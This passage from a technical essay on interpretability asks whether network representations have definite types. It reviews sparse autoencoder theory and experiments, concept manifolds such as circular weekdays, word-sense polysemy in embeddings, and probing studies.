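Real SAEs are too small to hold the whole atomic list and only approximate the activations. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature $i$ is active. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers the feature if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)}$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the share for the $j$-th most common feature and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of either dictionary. Any feature that is common enough, compared with everything the dictionary has no room for, gets a close match. As $m$ grows, the sum on the right shrinks, and the dictionary recovers more of the list, starting with the most common features. The theorem assumes that no feature always accompanies another, that training comes within a constant factor of the best possible error, and that the researcher has set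 the number of active features to $K$.

On this account, SAEs of different sizes each recover part of the same list of features. But if the frequency of features falls as the inverse square of their rank, the number guaranteed to be recovered grows only like $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the dictionary size, so the guarantee covers a smaller share of larger dictionaries. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than guaranteed.

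Hierarchies break the assumption that no feature always accompanies another, so a separate, third theorem covers families of one parent and two children, in which the parent is active whenever either child is. A large enough dictionary recovers features that are active on the same inputs as the parent and each child, up to a small error. Their directions and strengths remain partly arbitrary, because some of the child's contribution can move into the parent's without changing the sum. The result is still useful for typing because it settles which inputs belong to "dog" and "labrador", even though it leaves open how strongly they belong.

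The result differs from Dorrell's because the two concern different training objectives. An L1 penalty grows with the total strength of the active features, so merging "dog" with "labrador" always reduces it. The theorem of Peng and colleagues concerns a cap on the number of active features. Below the cap, activating a second feature adds no penalty. When the cap is too low, merging becomes worthwhile again because it makes room for another feature.

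The two accounts differ about L1 SAEs such as those of Templeton and colleagues. Peng and colleagues suggest that the penalty in those SAEs was too strong. Dorrell's condition on pairs of features doesn't depend on the penalty's strength, which implies that a weaker penalty would not restore the broad features in an optimal dictionary.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

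The first prediction is that many features of a small dictionary reappear in all larger ones. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, 72.6 per cent of the features for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. The proportion was lower at other sizes. For Gemini, it was 59.2 per cent at 512 features and 48.5 per cent at 32,768, even though features at 32,768 needed matches in only two larger dictionaries. The number of Gemini features with a match in every larger dictionary still rose with size, from 303 at 512 to 2,974 at 4,096 and 15,881 at 32,768. This fits the idea of a growing core of recovered features, but more than half of the features in the 32,768 dictionary lay outside that core.

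Common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 per cent of the time.

The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data share features. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five mixtures of data, and between 26 and 59 per cent of the features matched, depending on the pair of SAEs. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15 per cent of those directions matched, and usually almost none did, so similar data alone don't explain the agreement between SAEs. However, some of the mixtures contained the same datasets, which may have raised the higher figures.

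The third prediction is that large enough dictionaries contain both parents and children. The researchers labelled words by their first one or two letters, cities by country and continent, and organisms by biological classification. For each category, they chose the single SAE feature that best identified it on half the examples, then tested that feature on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average accuracy was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

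Some parent features disappeared and came back. The table gives the share of words with each opening that activated the Gemini feature for words starting with "a".

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed most of those words. Each feature mixed the broad "a" direction with a narrower one, so the SAE still used the "a" direction but had no feature that covered the whole category. The largest SAE had separate features for the broad category and the narrower ones.

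Dictionary size may have little to do with the parent's return. The two largest SAEs allowed 128 active features per text, while the one with 2,048 features allowed 32. When the researchers allowed 128 in the smaller SAEs too, the dip disappeared. This supports the view that splitting comes from the tool, but it also means that the list's contents depend on a setting whose correct value nobody knows.

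### What the tests leave open

The uniqueness theorem holds only if features are linear and sparse, and the experiments can't establish that they are. The theory predicts stable directions, but other accounts could predict some of them too. One rival explanation of instability is that some concepts lie along curved shapes, which an SAE can divide in many ways.

About 30 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues expect some failures, because small dictionaries mix atomic features that tend to occur together. For example, one Gemini feature responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate features in the largest dictionary. This explanation is reasonable, but it treats the largest dictionary's features as stand-ins for the atomic ones, and there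 is no larger dictionary to check them against. The problem also grows with dictionary size. Pairs of Gemini SAEs trained with different seeds had 87 per cent of their features in common at 4,096 features and 54.5 per cent at 32,768.

The matching threshold is also generous for typing. A cosine similarity of 0.7 lets two directions match when they are about 45 degrees apart. In the earlier labrador example, the merged direction has a similarity of 0.71 with the pure "dog" direction, so the two would count as a match even though one feature covers all dogs and the other only labradors. Comparing when features are active avoids this problem. On that measure, 59.7 per cent of the Gemini features and 66.4 per cent of the Nemotron features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries persisted.

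The choice of models also limits the evidence. An embedding is the model's final output, so there are no later layers in which to test whether a feature governs later computation. The GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues come closer, because removing stable features made the model's predictions worse. But they removed many features at once and measured the combined effect, which doesn't show that any one feature determines which operations apply. Peng and colleagues propose testing their predictions on the residual stream next.

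### A list without rules

If every network had exactly one list of features, that list would meet the first requirement for a crisp type system. It still would not determine which features are types and which are values. For example, "Lisbon" could be a type of its own or a value of the type "city".

The hierarchies that SAEs produce don't settle whether there is one correct list. In the largest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs by checking which features were active together. One chain runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Texts about Coltrane are usually about jazz, but he is a saxophonist, not a kind of jazz, so an operation that applies to musical styles may not apply to him. The pairs also allow exceptions, since a feature could qualify as a parent while inactive on more than a tenth of the texts where its child was active.

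The list also has no rules of combination. The atomic theory has one operation, addition, and any set of up to $K$ features can enter the sum. The uniqueness theorem requires rich data, and data are rich only if every set of $K$ features occurs. This assumption would fail in a network with strict typing, because some combinations would never occur in well-formed states. The recovery theorems have weaker assumptions that allow some features to exclude each other, but they don't cover what a combination produces either.

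Addition also ignores order, as with "cats chase dogs". For a headline in which Djokovic beats Nadal at Wimbledon, Peng and colleagues list features such as tennis, both players and a decisive victory. These features would be the same if Nadal had won. A type system would need "player" as a type and "beats" as an operation that takes two players in a definite order and returns a result.

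## Does a feature that varies continuously lack a type, or have a continuous one?

The atomic theory gives each feature one direction and one strength, but many concepts don't fit this format well. Weekdays return to their starting point after seven steps, and colours vary in both hue and lightness. In language models, the states for such concepts often lie along a manifold, a smooth and often curved shape with far fewer dimensions than the activation space. A value that can fall anywhere on a curve might seem to have no definite type, but it could also have a single type with a continuous range of values, as a temperature does.

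### Concepts on curves and surfaces

Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more such shapes in layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sets of prompts that differed mainly in one quantity, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and plotted the activation vectors along the few directions in which they varied most. Temperatures and ages lay along lines, days on a circle, years on a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface.

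In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace these shapes to the statistics of text. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear near each other, compared with chance, depends mainly on the interval between them. Word-embedding models, which learn one fixed vector for each word, make the dot product of two vectors reflect this quantity. So the dot product of two months must also depend only on the interval, and points on a circle have this property. If month $x$ has the position

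$$r\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{12}\right)$$

then its dot product with month $y$ is $r^2 \cos(2\pi(x-y)/12)$. A plain circle doesn't reproduce the statistics exactly, so the theory adds further pairs of coordinates, each smaller than the last, that complete two, three or more cycles a year.

The predicted shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and internal states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. When Karkada and colleagues treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates formed a closed loop, so the circle of months has meaningful positions between the months. The circle still appeared when they removed the statistics on how often months appear together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and they provide enough information to recover the order of the months.

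A shape in a plot of activations may not affect the network's output, so Bhalla and colleagues changed the activations and measured the effect. For each concept, they divided the range of values into 5 to 10 bins and found the centre of each bin's activation vectors. They moved the activation vector of one prompt through evenly spaced points between neighbouring centres and let the model continue. After the temperature prompts, for example, they added ", which is" and tracked the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. Later layers therefore use the position on the curve, as a type assignment requires.

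### A definite type with a continuous value

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation vector as a sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in M_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of active manifolds, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $M_i$, and $f_i$ converts that position into a vector in activation space. They call this an additive mixture of manifolds. If every manifold is a ray, a half-line that starts at the origin, the formula reduces to the weighted sum of the linear representation hypothesis. They use the formula as a working model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

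The formula separates which manifolds are present from the position on each, whereas a single coefficient combines the two. For "It's Wednesday and 19 degrees outside", $S$ contains the day manifold and the temperature manifold. A manifold is either in $S$ or not, but the position on it can vary continuously. If the manifolds serve as the list of types, $S$ gives the types that are present and each $m_i$ gives a value. The vector then resembles a record with optional fields, and continuous variation along a manifold doesn't rule out crisp types.

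A curve can separate a feature's presence from its absence more sharply than a direction does. When a feature is a ray, its strength can shrink towards zero, and a very weak value is hard to tell from absence. If the days of the week lie on a circle centred on the origin, every day contributes a vector of the same length and an absent day contributes nothing, so "no day" is a full radius away from all seven days. This gap closes if the radius can shrink, for instance because the network uses it to represent how relevant the day is.

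Neither the mixture nor the steering experiment shows which operations a position can enter. The experiment moved each state only to other values of the same concept, and did not put a temperature where a day was required by the later layers.

### Weekdays as seven members or as a circle

Suppose a network's states for the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle. One candidate type is an enumerated type with seven values, Monday to Sunday, and no value between Wednesday and Thursday. The other candidate is the whole circle, whose values are angles. In that type, the point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday is also a valid value, perhaps meaning midnight.

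The two types also suggest different operations. "Three days later" could be a table with seven entries or a rotation by about 154 degrees, which works on every angle. Karkada and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that circles help language models with such calendar arithmetic. The type depends on whether later layers round the angle to the nearest day. If they carry the in-between angle through the calculation, the type is the circle. If they treat every state near Wednesday exactly like Wednesday, the type has seven members in practice, and the circle is only the space that stores them.

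When Bhalla and colleagues moved a state from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's probabilities for the day names changed gradually. This result fits both a discrete type and a continuous one. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose Wednesday's score starts 4 points above Thursday's and the difference changes steadily until it is 4 points below. Considering only these two words, the probability of "Wednesday" starts at 98 per cent, falls to 88 per cent a quarter of the way along and reaches 50 per cent in the middle. The probability changes gradually even though the only possible answers are two separate words.

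At the midpoint, the model could be representing a time between the two days or be uncertain which day is right, and day names alone can't distinguish these cases. They are easier to tell apart for concepts whose intermediate values have names. A state between red and yellow represents a third value if it makes the model answer "orange", but not if it makes the model answer "red" half the time and "yellow" the other half.

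### States between values

The defence of crisp types depends on being able to tell, from the state, which manifolds are active and where on them the state lies. The simplest difficulty is that a state can lie off the curve. On the circle of days, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday lies in the direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, at 22 per cent of the normal distance from the centre. One could read it as an uncertain choice between Monday and Thursday, as a faint "Tuesday or Wednesday", or as no day at all.

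*The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small network that predicts the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The network's states for the car's positions form a curve. When the researchers moved the state along this curve, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the predicted image became garbled in places. This is close to a type error, since the network processes states on the curve properly and fails on states off it. But some straight lines crossed another part of the curve, and there the predicted car jumped to the corresponding position. A state can therefore seem well-typed but have the wrong value.

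An off-curve state may also belong to a larger type that the analyst hasn't considered. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the same mean and spread as the distribution. With the spread fixed at 100, the states for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. The researchers then steered states from the 300 end towards the 700 end. Predictions near 500 kept roughly the right spread when the steering followed the curve, but were much too spread out when it followed a straight line.

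The straight path still produced a meaningful prediction, a broad one of the kind the model also makes without steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. So a steered state that is ill-typed as "a mean, with the spread fixed at 100" could be well-typed as "a mean and a spread".

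Mean and spread also don't behave like two separate fields of a record. If they did, adding a point from a mean curve to a point from a spread curve would rebuild the state for any combination of the two, but Sarfati and colleagues report that this doesn't work. The result is compatible with the additive mixture if the whole surface counts as one manifold with two coordinates, but then the number of types depends on which quantities happen to add.

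### Manifolds that overlap

Two manifolds can share a subspace, much as two features can share a dimension. For example, days and months might each lie on a circle of radius 1 in the same plane. If the day is at 45 degrees and the month at −45 degrees, their sum is (1.41, 0). Swapping the angles gives the same sum, so the sum shows that both types are present but not which angle belongs to which. If the two points are opposite each other, the sum is zero, as if neither were active. Circles in perpendicular planes have neither problem. For planes at other angles, whether the network can separate the two types depends on the angle and the amount of noise.

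A curve can also pass close to itself, so that distant values have similar states. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, and Karkada and colleagues found that years with the same last digit or last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar states. Noise could then change the value from one century to another without changing its type, since the state would still represent a year.

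The word "May" is a harder case because it is also a verb. In word embeddings, which have one vector for both meanings, it lies off the circle of months. In Gemma, it stays off the circle through every layer when the prompt contains only the word, but the distortion fades in the later layers when the prompt specifies that it is a month. The representation of a single word can thus lie between two kinds until the surrounding text makes its meaning clear.

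### Positions that represent uncertainty

Bhalla and colleagues interpret the results of Karkada and colleagues as evidence that the geometry reflects uncertainty about which value a concept takes. But Karkada and colleagues derive the shapes from how often words appear together, and their theory does not cover how confident a model is in a particular case. The number experiments provide more direct evidence, because in them a state's position varies with the spread of the model's prediction.

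Uncertainty changes the type but doesn't necessarily make it vague. "A probability distribution over weekdays" is a definite type, different from "a weekday", and a program can enforce the distinction. But the plane containing the circle can't represent every such distribution separately, because a distribution over seven days takes six independent numbers and a plane has only two. If the network represents uncertainty by averaging the states of the possible days, the average of Monday and Thursday would coincide with many other mixtures, including some that give most of their weight to Tuesday, Wednesday and the days opposite them.

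The smaller coordinates in the theory of Karkada and colleagues could remove these coincidences. If the theory applies to weekdays, the days have two further pairs of coordinates, which complete two and three cycles a week. With all six coordinates, each mixture of the seven days gives a different point. But mixtures that differ only in the small coordinates lie close together, so a little noise could make them indistinguishable. Then a type assignment for distributions would hold only approximately.

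### How a dictionary breaks up a curve

Even if a network has one continuous type for days, an SAE may not show it as one item. Bhalla and colleagues call the ideal outcome "capture": a small fixed group of SAE features spans the subspace that contains the manifold and rebuilds every point on it. A circle lies in a plane, so two features would be enough, one for each coordinate, and their strengths would together give the position on the circle.

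They prove that an idealised method of finding the strengths achieves capture, up to a small error, if the dictionary contains such a group and no two of its directions overlap too much. For a manifold that needs $k$ directions, the overlap must be below $1/(2k-1)$, which is one third for a circle. Ordinary SAEs are further limited because their strengths can't be negative, so two perpendicular directions reach only a quarter of a circle around the origin unless the SAE adds a suitable constant.

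The alternative is tiling, in which each feature covers only part of the manifold. It has two forms:

- **Shattering:** the parts hardly overlap, so one feature takes over from another along the curve. Seven features, one for each weekday, would shatter the circle.
- **Dilution:** the parts overlap heavily, and several redundant features are active at every point. There might be separate features for Monday, for weekdays in general, for the start of something and for the days around a weekend.

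In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show why training can favour tiling. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1. As in the labrador example, one feature that points straight at a state has a lower penalty than two that combine to rebuild it. Adding features therefore keeps lowering the penalty, and on the circle the improvement stopped only once there were dozens of features.

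In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a manifold that an SAE could keep improving on by tiling it more finely, while every other feature was discrete. An SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features and used nearly all its other entries to tile the manifold. But when the researchers trained SAEs on shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs didn't tile them, and adding entries soon stopped helping. The researchers leave open which case describes SAEs on real networks.

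Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on data whose structure they knew because they had built it. They made 48 manifolds from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and placed them in a 128-dimensional space. Each test vector was a sum of points from four of the manifolds. Each SAE had 512 features, and the number that could be active at once ranged from 3 to 25 across SAEs. To score how well an SAE captured a manifold, the researchers chose a few of its features, about as many as the dimensions the manifold occupies, and measured how well those features alone reconstructed the manifold's contribution.

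Among the settings tested, the score was highest with about four active features. With fewer, unrelated manifolds had to share features. With many more, redundant features became active at each point, and the SAE moved into dilution. But four active features are too few to fully capture four manifolds at once, because most of the shapes need two or three each.

A different measure gave a higher optimum. The researchers recorded only whether each feature was active ($s_i = 1$) or inactive ($s_i = -1$) and fitted a statistical model in which the probability of a pattern is proportional to

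$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big)$$

The numbers $b_i$ account for how common each feature is, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures whether two features tend to be active together once the others are taken into account. Couplings are positive between features that capture a manifold and negative between features that shatter it. Dilution produces a mixture of the two. The couplings divided the features most cleanly by manifold when about 8 to 16 features could be active at once. How compactly an SAE represents a type is evidently different from how easily an analyst can find its features.

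### One type that looks like many

On Llama 3.1 8B, none of five kinds of SAE achieved compact capture on average. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more features than the manifold has dimensions, which Bhalla and colleagues classify as dilution. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that followed the last digit, activating once every ten years, and others that followed the decade.

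In a more extreme example from the Goodfire post, one curve in a language model orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The SAE features that rebuild this curve include 23 with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", statistical correlation, words related to absorption, and party names in legal opinions. Someone who treated each SAE feature as a type would have 23 apparently unrelated types and none for rhyme, the one quantity that varies along the curve.

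An SAE that tiles a circular weekday type returns seven features, each active near one day. It could return the same list for a network that has seven separate day features, so discrete-looking SAE features are weak evidence that the network's type is discrete. A better test would move the network's state through points between the days and examine whether later layers round it to the nearest day.

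Analysts can partly undo the damage by grouping features. Bhalla and colleagues compared several grouping methods on days, colours and temperature, using the top three SAE features for each. Grouping by similar direction failed to separate the concepts, but grouping by coupling separated them well, as did a simpler measure of which features are active together. When applied to a whole SAE, the coupling method found the known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard grouping as a workaround, because features that contribute to several manifolds disrupt it.

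### Curves or atoms as the cause of unstable dictionaries

SAEs trained with different random seeds differ in many of their features. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain part of this. Features can be spaced around a smooth circle from any starting point, so one run may put them at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and another at 30, 90 and 150. Both reconstruct the circle equally well. In the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues, by contrast, the list of directions is fixed, and dictionaries differ mainly because they have room for only part of it.

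| | Atomic theory | Manifold explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Sufficiently common features return in nearly the same directions | Tiles may shift along the curve, but the subspace stays the same |
| Larger dictionary | Earlier features return and rarer ones join them | Earlier tiles may move or divide as the tiling gets finer |
| Likely source of instability | Features too rare for the dictionary's size | Features that lie on smooth curves, even if the concept is common |
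| Best unit for a list of types | One direction | A manifold, or the group of features that covers it |

The published results of both groups do not settle the choice between the atomic theory and the manifold explanation. The growing core of persistent features that Peng and colleagues found fits the atomic theory, as does the greater persistence of common features. But under the manifold explanation rare features would also be less stable, because smaller tiles are rarer. Unstable GPT-2 features share a subspace across runs, but Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced that pattern without any curve, so it does not establish that the features lie on manifolds.

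Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that the feature directions matched poorly. When they restricted the comparison to the states on one manifold, the SAEs agreed much better. This supports the view that the manifold is more stable than its tiles. But the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the random seed, and it covered manifolds the researchers had already chosen. We therefore can't tell from it how much of the instability in a whole dictionary comes from curves.

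The two explanations can also be true of the same data. Suppose a circle's centre lies away from the origin, so that the circle and the origin together span three dimensions. Three directions placed around the circle can be combined with positive strengths to rebuild every point on it. Rotating all three about the circle's axis gives a different dictionary that works just as well. Every state is then a sum of a few directions, as the atomic theory assumes, but no single set of directions is the correct one. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply because it requires strengths that vary freely, and on this circle any two strengths determine the third.

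A direct test would train SAEs with many seeds and compare features on a known curve with features for unrelated concepts that are active equally often. If rarity alone causes the instability, the two sets should be about equally stable. If tiling causes it, the directions on the curve should vary more while their shared subspace stays fixed. Temperature would suit this test better than weekdays, because the states for seven named days may form seven clusters, and every run could then place its features on the same clusters even though the days lie on a circle.

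## Can a representation keep its type when context changes what it means?

A language model's state for "May" depends on whether the surrounding text makes it a month. Likewise, the activation vector for "bat" differs between "a fruit bat" and "a baseball bat", and both vectors change from layer to layer. This suggests a general argument against types, which is that a word with no fixed vector can't have a fixed type.

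The argument conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that context changes the value. "Red" suggests different shades in "red wine" and "red hair", but it is a colour in both, so its type can stay the same. The second is that context changes the type, as when "bat" is an animal in one sentence and sports equipment in another. The third is that the same direction in activation space affects later layers differently in different contexts.

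A word can change sense without changing type. "Bat" is a noun whether it means the animal or the club, so its type stays the same if types are grammatical categories, but changes from animal to artefact if types are kinds of thing.

### One vector for several senses

In a word-embedding model, all the senses of a word share one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, investigated what that vector contains. For "tie", they found roughly

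$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{drawn match}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{fastening}}$$

where each $\alpha$ is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. In their model of how text arises, a word's vector is the average of its contexts, up to a fixed linear map. If 60 per cent of the occurrences of "tie" concern clothing, so do 60 per cent of the contexts in the average.

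To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words in Wikipedia into invented words, each with two known senses, and trained vectors for them. The cosine similarity between the trained vector and the predicted sum was about 0.9 with 10 invented words and above 0.7 with 30,000, which replaced about 90 per cent of the vocabulary.

For real words, they estimated the sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The cosine similarity between a word's vector and the subspace spanned by its senses averaged 0.72 to 0.76, whereas a random vector in the same 300 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.1 to the subspace spanned by three random senses. Even at 0.76, though, over 40 per cent of the vector's squared length lies outside the subspace.

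A coefficient of 0.6 on the clothing sense of "tie" is a frequency, not a degree of membership, so it doesn't mean that any particular tie is 60 per cent clothing. The vector resembles a list of the word's senses with their usual proportions, and something else has to select one for each occurrence.

### Clusters or a continuum

Later models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) compared the vectors of two such models, BERT and ELMo, with human judgements of 112 ambiguous words. Each word appeared in four nearly identical sentences, two for each of two meanings. For "bat", the sentences used "fruit bat" and "furry bat" for the animal, and "wooden bat" and "baseball bat" for the sports equipment. Participants rated how related two uses of a word were, from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning).

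Pairs with the same sense averaged 3.46, and pairs with different senses averaged 1.31. Among different-sense pairs, the median was 0 for homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated, and 2 for polysemous words, whose meanings are related, as in "pet chicken" and "roast chicken".

Dictionary categories (same or different sense, homonym or polysemous word) explained 66 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. The distances between the models' vectors explained 37 per cent, and the two together explained 71 per cent. The ratings therefore followed the categories closely, with some gradation inside them. The distances were less categorical than the ratings, because they showed uses with the same sense as less related, and homonyms as more related, than participants judged them to be.

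The design favours two groups, because the researchers chose two dictionary senses for every word. It also kept the part of speech constant, so the results concern kinds of thing, not grammatical types. The models may do better on natural sentences. *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan, 2020) reports that distances between senses in BERT correlate with human judgements. Trott and Bergen cite this work as evidence that BERT can tell homonyms from polysemous words, though it barely did so on their own controlled sentences.

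Clear groups of uses are easy to find for a well-chosen word but harder to find in ordinary text. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026), the uses of "run" fall roughly into running a program, running on a treadmill and running for office, and a classifier recognises the sense about 85 per cent of the time. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) tests methods for discovering senses on a collection that keeps the natural mix of ambiguous and unambiguous words. No method that worked without labelled examples or a dictionary beat simply putting all occurrences of a word in one group.

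That failure shows that current methods can't simply read a definite list of senses off the vectors, but it doesn't prove that senses form a continuum. Many words in the collection have only one sense, so the simple rule is right about them and any method that splits them loses points. The correct answers also come from a dictionary, and dictionaries differ in how finely they divide senses.

### Why distance can mislead

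Two vectors can be close together and still have different effects. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared two uses of each ambiguous word at every layer of three language models. The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and partly converged in the late ones, where the models' predictions of the next word differed most. Someone who measured only late distances might conclude that the models no longer distinguished the senses. The late vectors may appear close because cosine similarity can depend mainly on a few very large coordinates, which may be much the same in both vectors.

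The researchers also moved vectors from one sentence to the other and report that the vectors from late layers determined the output. But one of their example pairs can't test this at the ambiguous word. These models process text from left to right, so each vector depends only on the text up to that point. In "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the vectors at "bank" are therefore identical in every layer. The model can determine which sense is meant only at a later position, so a type assigned to this occurrence of "bank" would have to attach to that position.

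When the clue comes before the ambiguous word, attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, can carry it to that word. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracks small language models during training, using pairs such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In some heads, attention to the first word changed in step with the model's success at distinguishing the senses. This is a correlation, so these heads are only candidates for the mechanism that selects the sense.

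### Pictures with two senses at once

In image generators, the selection can fail. Rassin and colleagues (2022) found that DALL-E 2, given a prompt containing "bat", often drew both an animal and a baseball bat. *Schrödinger's Bat* (White and Cotterell, 2022) reproduced the effect for some prompts in Stable Diffusion, a smaller generator. One was "a baseball bat inside a spooky cave", so the effect can occur even when the prompt specifies the sense.

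They suggest that the text encoder represents "bat" as a sum of its senses. A model that produces text has to choose one word at a time, but an image can show both objects. To test whether the generator can draw two things from a sum, they averaged the encodings of two different prompts, such as "goat" and "crown". Both objects appeared in 41.5 per cent of the images, only one in 55.2 per cent and neither in 3.3 per cent. These figures cover only pairs that had already produced both objects. Averaging "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal instead.

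A coefficient of 0.5 can't distinguish between the two situations in the pictures. A picture with a goat and a crown has two complete values of different types, whereas the hybrid looks more like a single value between cat and dog. Neither picture requires a state that only partly belongs to a type.

White and Cotterell also pushed the generator towards one sense by editing the encoding, which supports their account. For each sense, they constructed a direction that gives a positive reading when the prompt favours that sense and a reading near zero when it favours the other. If the encoding of an ambiguous prompt is a sum of the two senses, it should give positive readings on both directions, but the readings were mostly negative, which fits their account poorly. All these results come from 2022 generators, and later ones may behave differently.

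### Grammatical categories from layer to layer

If context and depth erased every type, grammatical categories should become harder to read in later layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested this on 25 language models and six languages, with 19 models for English and six for each of the other languages. At every layer, they trained linear probes to read a word's inflection (its grammatical form, such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme (the dictionary word behind the form, such as "walk" for "walked").

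Probes can memorise individual words, so the researchers also trained them on a control task in which each word form has one random label. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Linear probes | Inflection | Lexeme |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in English | About 0.9 to 1.0 at all layers | Starts at 0.8 to 1.0, then falls |
| Accuracy in Turkish | About 0.8 to 0.9 | Falls from 0.95 to 0.25 |
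| Selectivity across languages | 0.4 to 0.6 | Close to zero |

Inflection thus stays stable across layers, as a type should, while the word's identity becomes harder to decode in later layers. This may be partly because lexemes are harder to predict, since there are far more of them than inflections. Selectivity for lexemes is also close to zero, so even the high accuracy in early layers may come more from memorisation than from a representation of the lexeme.

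The study is a better test of stability across layers than across contexts. An ending such as "-ed" usually reveals the category without context. Forms with several functions, such as "walk" in "to walk" and "they walk", are harder, but Li and Subramani did not examine them separately. They also trained a new probe for each layer, so the category's direction may change between layers even if the category remains readable.

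### One direction with different effects

Even if every state had a definite type, a direction might not do the same thing in every state. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) derives this possibility from the threshold at which a ReLU neuron switches on. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to one linear map plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a flat-sided region called a polytope. Crossing into another region switches at least one neuron, which generally changes the map.

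Two neurons are enough to reverse a direction's effect. Let $a$ be the strength of a feature, between 0 and 1, and let $c$ be 1 in one context and 0 in another. Suppose a later layer computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(a + c - 1) - \text{ReLU}(a - c)$$

The result is $z = a$ when $c = 1$ and $z = -a$ when $c = 0$, so strengthening the feature raises the output in the first context and lowers it by the same amount in the second.

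The meaning of an activation vector can also depend on its magnitude. When Black and colleagues scaled up an image classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar, its classification changed to cheetah, even though the vector's direction stayed the same. A direction may therefore have a stable meaning only within a certain range of magnitudes.

Their own experiments give mixed support to the idea that regions matter more than directions. Boundaries between regions were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and this difference grew in later layers. But the difference was small, and it was absent in an untrained network. Contrary to their expectations, scaling activations up often changed the classifier's prediction where there were few boundaries. Most of the directions they extracted from one layer of GPT-2 also had a single meaning across regions.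 One reason may be that neighbouring regions differ by only one neuron, so their maps are usually similar.

Other work shows that a direction can have a particular meaning for only some inputs. Black and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who noted that many directions in BERT that seemed to have one meaning everywhere may have it only on part of the data. According to Li and Subramani, Lasri and colleagues (2022) found that BERT uses linear representations of singular and plural for grammatical agreement, but keeps them in separate subspaces for nouns and verbs. BERT therefore represents the type "plural" for both, but a direction found on nouns may not work on verbs.

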